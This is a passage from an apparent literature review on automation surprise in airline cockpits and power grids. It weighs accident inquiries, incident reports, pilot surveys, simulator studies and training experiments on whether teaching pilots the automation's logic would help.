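On the Lion Air flight, a sensor on the left side was sending false data about the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The captain's stall warning shook his control column from takeoff onward, and other alerts indicated that the left and right instruments showed different readings. When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS. The captain countered 21 MCAS activations with the trim switches on his control column, without telling the first officer. He then handed over control. The first officer did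 not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The accident began with an equipment failure, so it was not purely an automation surprise, but an engineer with the design documents could have predicted how MCAS would respond to the false data. The second MAX crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, suggests that giving crews information may not be enough. Barshi and colleagues write that the crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had received a refresher on how to disable it. One crash cannot show that this knowledge was useless, and reviewing a procedure is different from practising it in a simulator with several alarms going off.

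### Collections of reports

The Nagoya crash prompted the US regulator to review cockpit automation across aircraft types (FAA, 1996). Learmount reported that the review described 24 accidents and serious incidents, and that poor knowledge of the automation's modes and limits was one of the recurring factors. Kathy Abbott of NASA, who co-chaired the review team, told him that most pilots said they learned automation largely on the job, and that becoming competent took about a year of airline flying. The list shows that the problem extended beyond one manufacturer, but it cannot show what share of accidents the problem caused, because the team selected cases in which automation seemed to matter.

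Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System for US airline reports from 2012 that mentioned automation. They found 558, of which 234 described a surprise. In 64% of the surprises, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Unexpected mode changes were the surprising event in only 10 reports. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often change a crew's instructions.

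Trippe and Mauro could identify what led to the surprise in 213 reports. The counts below are calculated from their figures and are approximate where they gave only percentages.

| What led to the surprise | Reports |
|---|---|
| Pilot action while trying to follow a controller's instruction | 73 |
| Pilot action while dealing with an equipment problem | 28 |
| Pilot action with no outside trigger | 39 |
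| Automation or another aircraft system | 51 |
| Weather, other outside conditions or other causes | 22 |

Pilots' actions therefore played a part in about two-thirds of these cases. Trippe and Mauro concluded that a better understanding of the automation would probably reduce surprises. They suggested teaching pilots what each mode controls, where it gets its data and its targets, and what it does when it reaches a target.

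This syllabus is sensible, but 140 is not the number of surprises it would have prevented. In many reports, the automation did what the pilots had programmed, but they had programmed it incorrectly. A pilot who understands the flight management computer perfectly can still enter the wrong waypoint when a controller changes the route at a busy moment. The table does not separate such slips from gaps in knowledge. Trippe and Mauro also recommended displays that show the predicted path and fewer late changes by controllers.

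The reports are also a poor guide to how often automation surprises occur. Pilots choose whether to file them, and can report only what they or a controller noticed. Controllers spotted 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did, so some smaller deviations may have gone unnoticed. Of the reports that mentioned automation, 42% described a surprise, but this figure doesn't measure how many flights include one. Surveys and simulator studies are better suited to estimating that.

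*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) drew on a wider range of evidence. The working group, whose members came from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities, analysed accidents, major incidents, NASA reports and observations of crews on airline flights. Such observations can show how often pilots make similar errors without an accident. The group noted that airline accident rates were the lowest ever and that automated systems had contributed significantly to this.

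According to press coverage of a draft, quoted by Brazier (2013) on a human-factors blog, some pilots lacked in-depth knowledge and skills for controlling the flight path, partly because training methods and the time allotted may have been inadequate. The same coverage reported that roughly two-thirds of the pilots in the accidents and selected incidents had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with flight computers. This figure does not measure how often misunderstanding the automation's logic led to an accident, because it combines trouble with manual flying and computer mistakes, some of which may have been typing errors.

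### The 2011 blackout in Arizona and California

On September 8, 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment, and a major power line into Southern California shut down. The grid should have withstood the loss of one line, but eleven minutes later about 2.7 million customers in the US and Mexico had no power. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, carried out the official inquiry (FERC and NERC, 2012).

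Much of the cascade was automatic. A protective relay measures conditions such as the current on a line or transformer and disconnects the equipment when they pass a set limit. Larger schemes apply similar rules to parts of the network. One, at the San Onofre nuclear plant, was set to cut San Diego off from the grid to the north if the total current on five lines stayed above 8,000 amps.

| Time | Event | Current on the five lines afterwards |
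|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Arizona line shuts down | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | Two Coachella Valley transformers begin to disconnect | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | Ramon transformer disconnects | Up to 7,800, then about 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant disconnect | About 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | Another line disconnects | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | A remedial action scheme trips generators in Mexico | 9,500 |
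| 15:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects a line out of the San Diego system | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts off San Diego | Blackout follows within seconds |

The California grid operator knew the flow on the five lines was over its normal limit, but believed it had 30 minutes to reduce the flow. It called up extra power stations, some of which needed 20 minutes to start. Neither the operator nor the coordinator for the whole western grid had an alarm for the 8,000-amp threshold, and nobody was monitoring it. The coordinator's staff noticed the open breakers only after the scheme had acted.

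This automation surprise met all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions: the scheme acted without an immediate command from an operator, the operators had a gap in their knowledge, and feedback was weak. The operators were not watching for the scheme at all, so this was not mode confusion, in which an operator mistakes one setting for another. The scheme had never activated before, and its owner, Southern California Edison, had not studied how it would affect the grid. A trainer could have taught operators the threshold, but not the full consequences of crossing it, because nobody had worked them out.

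Staff at the Imperial Irrigation District, the utility that owned the transformers, had more information but still misjudged the time available. They planned to respond to the loss of the Coachella Valley transformers by starting gas turbines, which takes about 10 minutes. The relays were set to disconnect the transformers at 127% of their normal rating. When the Arizona line went out, the load jumped to 130%, and both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds. A monitoring program had calculated 44 minutes earlier that losing one transformer would overload the other beyond its relay setting, but the operator did not have that display open and the program had no audible alarm.

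The utility's information about its relays could also be wrong. It had planned for the Ramon transformer to disconnect at 120% of its normal rating, but somebody had mistakenly set the relay to 207%. An instructor who taught from the plan would have given operators the wrong number. The mistake helped in this case, because the transformer stayed connected about four minutes longer than it would have at the intended setting.

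The remedial action scheme in the table worked as designed but made the situation worse. Engineers had installed it to prevent overloads on equipment including a transformer, which was at only 38% of its normal rating when the scheme acted. The scheme tripped 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico, which forced San Diego to draw more power through the five lines that were already over the threshold.

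Training was of little use in Arizona without the right display. Operators at the utility told the western coordinator that they would restore the failed line within minutes, and the coordinator held off acting on the five lines partly for that reason. But the voltage angles at the line's two ends were about 72 degrees apart, and a relay would block reconnection if the difference exceeded 60 degrees. The operators had trained to deal with large angle differences, but their tools could not show them the angle until they had re-energised the line from one end. FERC and NERC commented that the training "does little good" if operators cannot tell whether there is a difference.

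The inquiry could test some explanations by simulation, which is difficult after an air crash. Its engineers built a computer model of the grid, checked it against recordings from the day, and reran the blackout with changes. If the remedial action scheme had disconnected its line without tripping the generators, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps and San Diego would probably have kept its power. This simulation is much stronger evidence about the scheme's design than an investigator's judgement alone.

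The model could not simulate what better-informed operators would have done. FERC and NERC considered it possible that training on the 8,000-amp threshold, with a procedure for disconnecting customers as the current approached it, would have prevented the separation. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 megawatts of demand in two to two and a half minutes. The inquiry equates 8,000 amps with 3,100 megawatts, so this would have removed roughly

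240 × 8,000 / 3,100 ≈ 620 amps

Subtracting that from the final 8,700 leaves about 8,080, still just over the threshold. This is a crude estimate, since a lower load would have changed the later events, and operators who started early might have disconnected more. But they would have had to cut off customers within a few minutes, while colleagues in Arizona were telling them the line was about to return.

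## Surveys, written tests and simulator studies of what pilots understand

Accident investigations and reporting systems miss some automation surprises, so researchers have surveyed pilots, given them written problems and tested them in simulators. Pilots appear less knowledgeable in the tests than in their own accounts, partly because they can't report gaps they don't know about.

### How often surprises happen

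De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three surprises a year. The median pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every

(28 × 12) / 3 ≈ 110 flights

Most of the surprises were minor. Fewer than 10% led to an "undesired aircraft state", the industry's term for a position, speed or configuration that reduces the margin of safety, and one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimated that every one to three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. At that rate, 1,000 pilots at an airline would count at least 300 a year, although both pilots on a flight may count the same event.

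These figures depend on what pilots remember and, as in Sarter and Woods's survey, on who chose to answer. The researchers recruited pilots through the Dutch pilots' union, pilots' websites and briefings before flights. The estimate of three a year is probably the right order of magnitude, but a small change in it would not be good evidence of progress.

Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and in duty periods of more than eight hours. The first two findings suggest that knowledge matters. The third suggests that something else matters too, because pilots know the same rules late in a duty period as they did at the start. However, a longer duty period also leaves more time for a surprise to happen.

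### Trust, discovery and cause

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to choose between the two psychological accounts of surprise, complacency and sensemaking. They concluded that the answers fitted sensemaking on all three points where the accounts differ, but there are problems with each of these points.

The first is trust. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 (59%) said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 17 (9%) chose one of the three ratings for the largest loss of trust. De Boer and Dekker treat this as evidence against the complacency account, in which even one contradiction may reduce trust considerably. But the median pilot in the survey had 7,500 flying hours and had presumably been surprised many times before, so that pilot's trust may already have settled at a level that allows for surprises. A fairer test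 would follow pilots who are new to an aircraft through their first few surprises.

De Boer and Dekker also report a statistically significant result for the trust ratings, but their test compared the ratings with an even spread across the six options. Neither account predicts an even spread, so rejecting it doesn't support either account.

Most of the pilots (89%) said they had noticed the surprise themselves. An alerting system had warned 7%, a colleague had told 5%, and none had heard about it from air traffic control. However, the questionnaire asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours events that the pilot noticed first. In the NASA incident reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed, controllers spotted most of the course deviations before the crew did. The two sets of data probably contain different kinds of event.

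The third point, cause, matters most for training, and here the published percentages seem to use two different bases. Pilots could tick several causes, and they ticked 315 in total for the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker report too much trust or complacency as 38 cases, or 12%, which is a share of the 315 causes; as a share of the 180 events, it would be 21%. The 63% they give for "system malfunction" can't be a share of the causes, because 63% of 315 is 198, which is more than the number of events. They also note in their chart's caption that the total exceeds 100% because pilots could give several answers, which suggests that the chart's percentages are shares of events.

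The table below shows all five causes on the same base. A tilde marks counts calculated from the published percentages, assuming these are shares of events.

| Cause | Published figure | Mentions | Share of 180 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | ~113 | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | ~43 | 24% |
| Too much trust or complacency | 12% | 38 | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | 19% | ~34 | 19% |
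| Lack of situational awareness | 8% | 25 | 14% |

On this base, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, which reverses the published order. If the counts of 38 and 25 are wrong, the published order could still be right. Pilots also rated how often each factor plays a part in surprises generally, and lack of knowledge scored higher, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale. Both differences are too small to support a theory.

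De Boer and Dekker's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how they interpret "system malfunction". They point out that a pilot might use the phrase for broken equipment, for a design that doesn't do what its designer intended, or for a correctly working system that the pilot has misunderstood. They argue that the last must be the most common, because certification makes faults and design errors rare in aviation.

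But surprises are also rare. If each pilot has three a year and 63% involve a malfunction, real faults occurring about twice a year per pilot, or once in roughly 180 flights, could account for all of those answers. Pilots could also tick a box to say they lacked knowledge, and most didn't. In De Boer and Dekker's favour, a pilot with a wrong mental model may sincerely believe that the aircraft is at fault. Maintenance records for the flights could show which reading is right, but the survey was anonymous and relied on the pilots' own descriptions.

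In one of those descriptions, a pilot had programmed a new approach while already flying one. In lateral navigation mode, the aircraft can then turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot wrote that it was clear why this happens, but that "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". The pilot was surprised despite knowing the rule, because it hadn't come to mind in time. This fits sensemaking well, but it also means that teaching pilots the rules can't prevent every surprise.

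### Explaining surprises on paper

A written test can show what pilots know without asking them to rate their own knowledge. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots short descriptions of events in which automation that was working properly did something unexpected, and asked them to list as many explanations as they could. Of the 202 questionnaires they received, 178 were complete and clear enough to use. Each pilot saw three of the five events. All 178 answered the one about takeoff, and 89 answered each of the others.

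An explanation was acceptable if it gave an accurate cause, even if the pilot didn't explain how the cause led to the behaviour. Suggesting a fix without giving a cause didn't count.

| Event | What the pilot needed to know | All explanations acceptable | At least one acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft turns sharply towards the localizer, the radio beam along the runway's centreline, and flies through it | At a steep angle, high speed or short distance, the aircraft can't turn tightly enough | 83% | 91% |
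| The pilot selects a lower altitude as altitude capture begins, and the aircraft keeps climbing | How capture mode responds to a new altitude | 49% | 58% |
| The pilot selects a new heading just after takeoff, and the aircraft flies straight on | The automation keeps to the takeoff track until it reaches a set height | 48% | 68% |
| The pilot enters a change of runway, and the aircraft stays on its old heading | The change can leave a gap in the stored route, and the computer then holds the last heading | 29% | 42% |
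| The pilot programs a descent in VNAV, and the aircraft misses its altitude restrictions | Whether it can meet them depends on its position, height and speed, through a calculation that pilots don't see | 21% | 39% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%. Those numbers appear in its table as counts of pilots.)

Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as the automation becomes more complex. Pilots face the same geometry when they intercept the localizer by hand, so they can work out the answer from ordinary flying. For the next two events, they have to remember a rule that has no equivalent in manual flight. In the last two, the answer depends on how the flight management computer stores and uses data, most of which it doesn't display.

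This explanation is plausible, but five events are too few to establish it. The harder problems also gave the pilots less information. The only details in the VNAV question, for instance, were that the pilot had programmed the descent properly and the aircraft had missed the restrictions. The researchers also told pilots to answer even if an event didn't apply to the aircraft they were currently flying.

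The scoring may also be uncertain. Mauro and colleagues attribute the altitude-capture event to the autopilot ignoring new inputs while it is in capture mode. But an autopilot that ignored new inputs would level off at the original altitude, and in their description the aircraft doesn't level off at all. Degani and Heymann's rule, that selecting a lower altitude cancels the capture, fits better. Specialists may have explained an event they chose themselves incompletely, so it is not surprising that half of the pilots struggled with it.

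Rank, years of flying, total hours and recent hours did not predict which pilots would give good explanations, even though the captains averaged almost 11,000 flying hours and the first officers about 2,400. Hours in automated aircraft did not help either, and if anything, pilots with more of them gave slightly worse explanations. This agrees with Javaux's argument that ordinary flying doesn't correct a simplified rule.

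The pilots' confidence did rise with experience. Captains rated the flight management system as more reliable, predictable and understandable than first officers did. Fewer than 5% of all the pilots said they knew only a small or very small amount about automation. (They also rated the flight management system as less understandable than the hydraulics, engines or electrical system. The only thing they found harder to understand was the crew.)

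Mauro and colleagues asked pilots where they had learned about automation and how much. The source of a pilot's training did not predict success, but this is weak evidence about whether training can work, because the study did not compare good lessons with poor ones or with none. The result is consistent with the researchers' view that existing courses mostly teach procedures and leave pilots without a deep understanding of automation.

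### Four questions for teaching a mode

Mauro and colleagues propose a fuller version of Trippe and Mauro's syllabus, in which instructors answer four questions about every mode:

1. What is the mode controlling, such as pitch or thrust?
2. What data about the aircraft does it use, and from which source?
3. What target is it pursuing, and where was that target set?
4. What will it do when it reaches the target, or fails to reach it?

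An instructor might answer them this way for the 737-300's vertical speed mode during a climb, using the behaviour that Sarter and Woods describe.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Controlled | The rate of climb, by raising or lowering the nose |
| Data | The aircraft's vertical speed, and its airspeed for the protection limit |
| Target | The rate the pilot set on the mode control panel |
| Met or missed | The aircraft holds the rate until it nears the selected altitude, then levels off; if the airspeed leaves its permitted range first, the automation reverts to level change mode |

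The last row contains the rule that surprises pilots. A course that teaches only which button to press can leave out this rule, because the button works even if the pilot doesn't know it. Pilots also need to know much less to answer the four questions than to learn Javaux's 44 rules. But the questions leave out most of the conditions that determine whether a mode will engage, so a pilot who could answer all four might still not know that the altitude hold switch does nothing in glide slope mode.

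Mauro and colleagues based the questions on their view of what a working mental model requires, and did not test the questions by using them to teach pilots.

### Tests in the simulator

Pilots answering a questionnaire have time to think and aren't flying an aircraft. To find out what knowledge pilots can use in flight, Sarter and Woods tested 20 of them in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around problems from their earlier survey and training observations, and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

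Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach. The pilots had more trouble in less common situations, especially those that allow little time.

Shortly before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers towards takeoff thrust, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will advance again. Above that speed, it switches to a hold mode and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers prompted them, three realised they had missed this step, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand to be safe.

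One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting was just the standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise, so memorising the procedure would have been enough to answer the question. Three others understood what the autothrottle does during takeoff but did not apply this knowledge to the question. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts a person can recite but doesn't use when a situation calls for them.

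The next test concerned approach mode, in which the autopilot follows the localizer and glide slope to the runway. The researchers asked what the pilot would do if a controller suddenly ordered a change of heading and altitude to avoid other traffic. Three methods work:

- pressing the go-around switches
- turning off the autopilot and both flight directors
- retuning the navigation radio

Three pilots knew all of these methods and seven knew none. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button again or selecting altitude hold. A pilot who tried a wrong method first would lose time while on a possible collision course.

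Both results come from what pilots said they would do. They are better evidence than a questionnaire because the pilots were at the controls with the displays in front of them. But the pilots might well have reacted correctly if they had seen the throttle levers creeping forward, as some said afterwards.

Sarter and Woods simulated a loss of the glide slope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glide slope indicator and the guidance bars simply disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it. The researchers did not time the pilots precisely, so they could not give an average.

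Trainees and pilots with line experience differed clearly on only three of the tasks. One was predicting what happens if the pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. None of the six trainees could answer, and neither could five of the 14 experienced pilots. Five of the trainees also forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering its target, compared with two of the experienced pilots.

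Experienced pilots were also better at choosing a mode to suit the situation. When asked to follow a radio course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the mode control panel, which is quick and lets the pilot keep looking outside. Five of the six trainees chose lateral navigation, which meant typing an invented waypoint into the flight computer. At 29,000 feet, where they had more time, most of the experienced pilots used the computer too.

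These findings help show why experienced pilots reported fewer surprises in the Dutch survey but explained surprises no better than beginners in Mauro and colleagues' written test. Experience seems to teach pilots which modes to use and which to avoid. A pilot who keeps to a few familiar modes will meet fewer surprises, without understanding the other modes any better, until a controller's instruction or a fault makes one of them necessary.

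The failure rates in the simulator can't be applied to ordinary flights because Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected pilots to find difficult, and tested only 20 volunteers on one type of aircraft. The study is strongest as evidence that qualified pilots can fly the aircraft normally for years with these gaps in their understanding.

The same two researchers later studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy. They collected pilots' reports of surprises and ran another study in a full simulator. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all. The problem was not limited to the 737's displays or to first-generation glass cockpits.

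### Looking at the display without understanding it

Tests of knowledge don't show whether a pilot would notice which mode is active. In Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, airline pilots flew simulated approaches in flight path angle mode, which makes the aircraft descend at a chosen angle. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended too steeply. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well below its intended path.

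The experimenter caused the mode change, so training in mode logic could not have helped these pilots predict it. They could have caught it only by checking the displays and recognising what they saw. The result is therefore strong evidence that monitoring can fail separately from knowledge, though it comes from a small group and one kind of error.

Eye tracking can help distinguish a pilot who never looked at an indication from one who looked but didn't understand it. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult automation events, while the researchers recorded their eye movements, their actions and what they knew about the modes. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite the study as evidence that looking at an indication does not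 guarantee that a pilot is aware of it or understands it. They add that a pilot can also be aware of information without having looked straight at it.

Where pilots look may depend on what they understand. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* that pilots who handled a set of challenges successfully spent more time looking at the most relevant information, and shifted between the main flight display and the navigation display according to the problem. Zaal and colleagues question whether instructors can identify and teach a fixed pattern of scanning. If good scanning comes from knowing what to expect, teaching pilots about the automation could also improve their monitoring. The study can't show this, because the better pilots may have differed in other ways.

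This research does not clearly favor either complacency or ignorance of the automation's rules as the explanation for surprise, and pilots evidently have both problems. Either could explain why pilots stare at a display for minutes without seeing that an indicator has gone. The knowledge tests are more useful here. Seven pilots could name no way out of approach mode when asked directly, in a quiet moment and with their full attention on the question, which complacency can't explain. But ignorance of the rules can't explain why Johnson and Pritchett's pilots failed to notice the wrong mode.

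### What pilots leave out of surveys

Sarter and Woods asked similar questions in their survey and their simulator study, so we can compare what 737-300 pilots reported with what other pilots could do when tested.

| Subject | Reports from the 135 pilots surveyed | Result among the 20 pilots tested |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical navigation | 38 reports about its logic and calculations | 11 did not know how it holds its target speed in a path descent |
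| Uncommanded mode changes | 28 reports, mostly about the reversion from vertical speed mode | 11 could not say what too steep a climb in that mode would cause |
| Leaving approach mode | 6 reports of being unable to do it | 7 knew no method that works |

The first two subjects come up often in normal flying, and pilots often complained about them. The third comes up rarely. About one in three of the pilots tested had no solution for it, but an airline might treat it as minor because only six reports mentioned it. In one of those reports, a controller told a crew on final approach to stop descending and turn 90 degrees left. The pilots tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither would engage, and they eventually switched off all the automation.

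The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and the number of reports doesn't measure how many pilots lack knowledge. But it suggests that surveys find the problems pilots meet often and miss those that appear only in unusual situations.

Pilots' general opinions of their own knowledge are less useful still. One participant said after the simulator tasks, "I never knew that I did not know this." In the survey, 51% of pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the 737-300 agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand, while 67% of those with more hours disagreed. Some of that confidence is justified, since experienced pilots did better than trainees on a few of the simulator tasks, but on most they did about as badly.

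Written explanations avoid this overconfidence and are cheap enough to collect from hundreds of pilots, but they can overstate or understate how well a pilot would handle the automation in flight. A pilot with time to think may recall a rule that would not come to mind during a busy approach, while another may explain it poorly on paper but still do the right thing when the displays provide a reminder. Simulator tests come closest to real flying, but volunteers expect something to happen, and the expense limits most tests to between 12 and 20 pilots.

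An airline can best find out what its pilots understand by using incident reports and surveys to identify the automation modes that cause trouble, then testing pilots on those modes in a simulator. The tests should also include rare situations that nobody has reported as a problem.

### Where pilots learn about automation

The pilots in Mauro and colleagues' study said they had learned most from airline courses, airline manuals and their own experience. First officers gave more credit than captains did to their training before joining an airline. Mauro and colleagues suggest that the content of early training may be changing as advanced automation becomes more common in training aircraft.

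That early teaching may be uneven. Bender and Hayden (2025), in *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, interviewed four flight instructors and seven pilots in training, most of them students or recent graduates of an aviation university. The instructors gave different figures, between five and ten hours, for the time they spent on automation in the instrument flying course. They taught mainly through demonstration and practice, and gave priority to manual flying. They said it was ultimately up to the student to learn the automation.

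The trainees felt prepared to take over manually when necessary, but some complained that their automation training had been informal, inconsistent or short on detail. They asked for dedicated lessons and more time to practise. They found it hardest to program the system, to check in flight that they had programmed it correctly, and to adapt to different equipment in different aircraft.

Six of the seven trainees said that when they had trouble with the automation, they disconnected it and flew by hand. This is usually the safe thing to do, and their instructors encourage it, but a pilot who does it every time may never find out what the automation was doing. Bender and Hayden did not test what the trainees knew, and their eleven interviews are too few to show how flight schools in general teach automation. The trainees were also learning on equipment much simpler than an airliner's.

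## Experiments on training pilots to understand automation logic

Pilots have gaps in their knowledge of automation, but teaching them its logic may not prevent surprises. The lessons might raise test scores without changing what pilots do in flight, or take up simulator hours that pilots could use better. The cleanest way to find out is to give two groups the same practice, explain the logic to only one, and compare how well they handle a situation new to both.

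### Does an explanation help?

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) reports this comparison with 40 volunteers and a simple control panel. The panel had a power switch, a three-position knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and the volunteers had to make one of the lights flash.

Half of the volunteers learned to do this by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a short description of how the device worked inside. The description borrowed from Star Trek and presented the panel as the controls for a starship's weapons. Power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, the knob selected one of them, and a button released its energy. These volunteers had to answer every quiz question correctly before continuing. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions,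 and took their tests without the diagram.

| Measure | With explanation | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after about a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts used after about a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

The shortcuts are the most interesting result. Kieras and Bovair deliberately put unnecessary steps into four of the procedures. For example, if the booster's light stayed off, nothing further along could work, so turning the knob and pressing the button before reporting a fault was pointless. People who knew how the power flowed could work this out themselves.

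The explanation took time, though. Volunteers needed an average of 1,141 seconds to learn it, and it saved them only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At 76 seconds saved per procedure, it would have paid for itself after

1,141 / 76 ≈ 15 procedures

so rote learning was the faster choice for someone who had only ten to learn and would never need to improvise. An airline pilot has far more to learn.

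Knowing how the device worked also led to some mistakes. The group given the explanation made fewer errors overall, 174 against 300, but more often gave up without pressing the firing button, wrongly concluding that the device couldn't work. The published percentages imply that they did this about 49 times, compared with about 15 for the rote group. Both groups did badly when the weapon itself had failed. The right response was to report the fault, but most people tried the second accumulator first, because that had worked in other malfunctions. After a week, only 11% of the explanation group's responses to this fault were correct, compared with 21% of the rote group's. This looks like Javaux's inferential simplification, in which people extend a pattern to a case that doesn't fit it.

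In a second experiment, ten more people had to work out the procedures for themselves. All five who had studied the explanation began with a procedure that requires at least seven actions, and they took 7.4 on average. Four of the other five began with one that requires at least five, and they took 26. But on the malfunctions, the group without the explanation improved from 23.1 actions in the first round to 8.2 in the third, about the same as the group with the explanation. Trial and error worked because the lights responded at once and mistakes did no harm. Airline flying is less suited to learning this way. Mumaw noted that pilots on the line get too little feedback on what the automation is doing, have no instructor to ask, and may find complex automation inconsistent.

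### Which knowledge helps

The explanation in those experiments combined an entertaining story, some invented physics, and a diagram of the connections. Kieras (1984) separated these elements in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. He divided 30 people into four groups and counted the actions they needed to work out each procedure.

| | Learned what each control was connected to | Did not learn this |
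|---|---|---|
| With the Star Trek story | 6.3 actions | 17.7 actions |
| Without the story | 6.3 actions | 24.3 actions |

The group in the top right corner had studied a text of similar length on the principles behind the weapon, with its own diagram and quiz. They learned why the weapon needed so much energy and how it stored that energy, but not which switch controlled which part. They did not do significantly better than the people who had learned nothing about the device. Kieras concluded that the useful knowledge was how the controls, components and lights were connected, and that power flows along those connections.

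An explanation therefore helps if the operator can use it to work out what to do. By this standard, a pilot gains a good deal from learning that flight level change mode depends on the airspeed sensor and vertical speed mode does not, but little from a lecture on control theory. Answering Mauro and colleagues' four questions about a mode requires this kind of knowledge.

These experiments are the best evidence that explaining a system's logic can help by itself, because the explanation was the only planned difference between the groups. But the panel was much simpler than an autopilot, and it never changed mode on its own. The results show that people can reason from a diagram to an action, but not whether they can also foresee an indirect mode change during a busy approach.

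### From software to practice drills

Kieras and Bovair could explain their device accurately because they had invented it. An instructor explaining an autopilot has to find out its rules, and manuals can be incomplete or wrong. *Autopilot Tutor* describes a web-based course that Sherry, Feary and colleagues built directly from the design diagrams and code of a real autopilot. Sherry worked for Honeywell, an avionics manufacturer.

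They first listed what the autopilot can do. Its behaviour at any moment consists of three targets (altitude, speed and vertical speed) and the ways it is using thrust and pitch to reach them. Their lists of possible values allow

3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324

combinations, although the autopilot can produce only some of them. The annunciator doesn't distinguish all of those. The same label can appear when the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude and when it is flying away from it.

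The team then reorganised the rules around goals pilots would recognise, such as climbing to the selected altitude and holding it. For each goal, trainees learn which control to use in which situation, and how to tell from the displays which goal is active. The full table of conditions stays available on the screen. Expert users found it helpful when they explored the autopilot, but novices did not use it. An accurate list of rules is a starting point for a lesson, but it won't teach a beginner much on its own.

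Most of the learning comes from drills. In one, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller tells the pilot to climb to 6,000. The trainee has to choose the right action, which is to dial in the new altitude and pull the knob, and then predict which label will appear and which goal the autopilot will adopt. The program corrects mistakes immediately. Because trainees have to commit to an answer, they discover mistakes they might miss if they only watched the climb, which can seem obvious afterwards.

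At first, the screen also gives help that a cockpit doesn't. Labels beside the knobs show what each one would do in the current situation, and a marking on the altitude scale shows where altitude capture will begin. The program gradually removes this help as the trainee improves. But Degani and Heymann's objection still applies, because real cockpit displays don't show where a capture began. A trainee may learn to estimate that height from the rate of climb, but can only estimate it once the marking is gone.

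Sherry and colleagues suggested that pilots could repeat the drills during recurrent training or layovers to restore rules they had forgotten or oversimplified in the way Javaux described. The team planned to compare the tutor with ordinary flight manuals by testing whether airline pilots chose the right actions and made correct predictions, but the paper has no results. Even if pilots had done clearly better with the tutor, there would have been some doubt about the cause, because the tutor offers both better rules and much more practice than a manual.

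Researchers at Georgia Tech had built a similar program, the VNAV Tutor, to teach vertical navigation (VNAV), the mode pilots complained about most. *Operator modeling in commercial aviation*, a report on the group's research grant, lists the tutor beside other aids for keeping crews aware of what the automation is doing. It taught the different ways VNAV controls the aircraft and how the settings on the mode control panel interact with the stored route. Its developers evaluated it with airline pilots and reported an improvement.

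Boeing designed its training around the pilot's tasks instead of the code. In the session that Mumaw recommended, a trainee at a desktop simulator gets a realistic problem, such as an air traffic controller's request to descend early. The trainee chooses a mode, sets it up with guidance, and then discusses with the instructor what the example shows about the automation in general. Boeing's supporting document had linked levels for tasks, modes and underlying concepts, so that a pilot could move from how to descend early to why a mode behaves as it does. Mumaw presented this as work in progress, and Boeing still had to test whether the material improved pilots' performance.

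### Learning a jet's automation in a small aircraft

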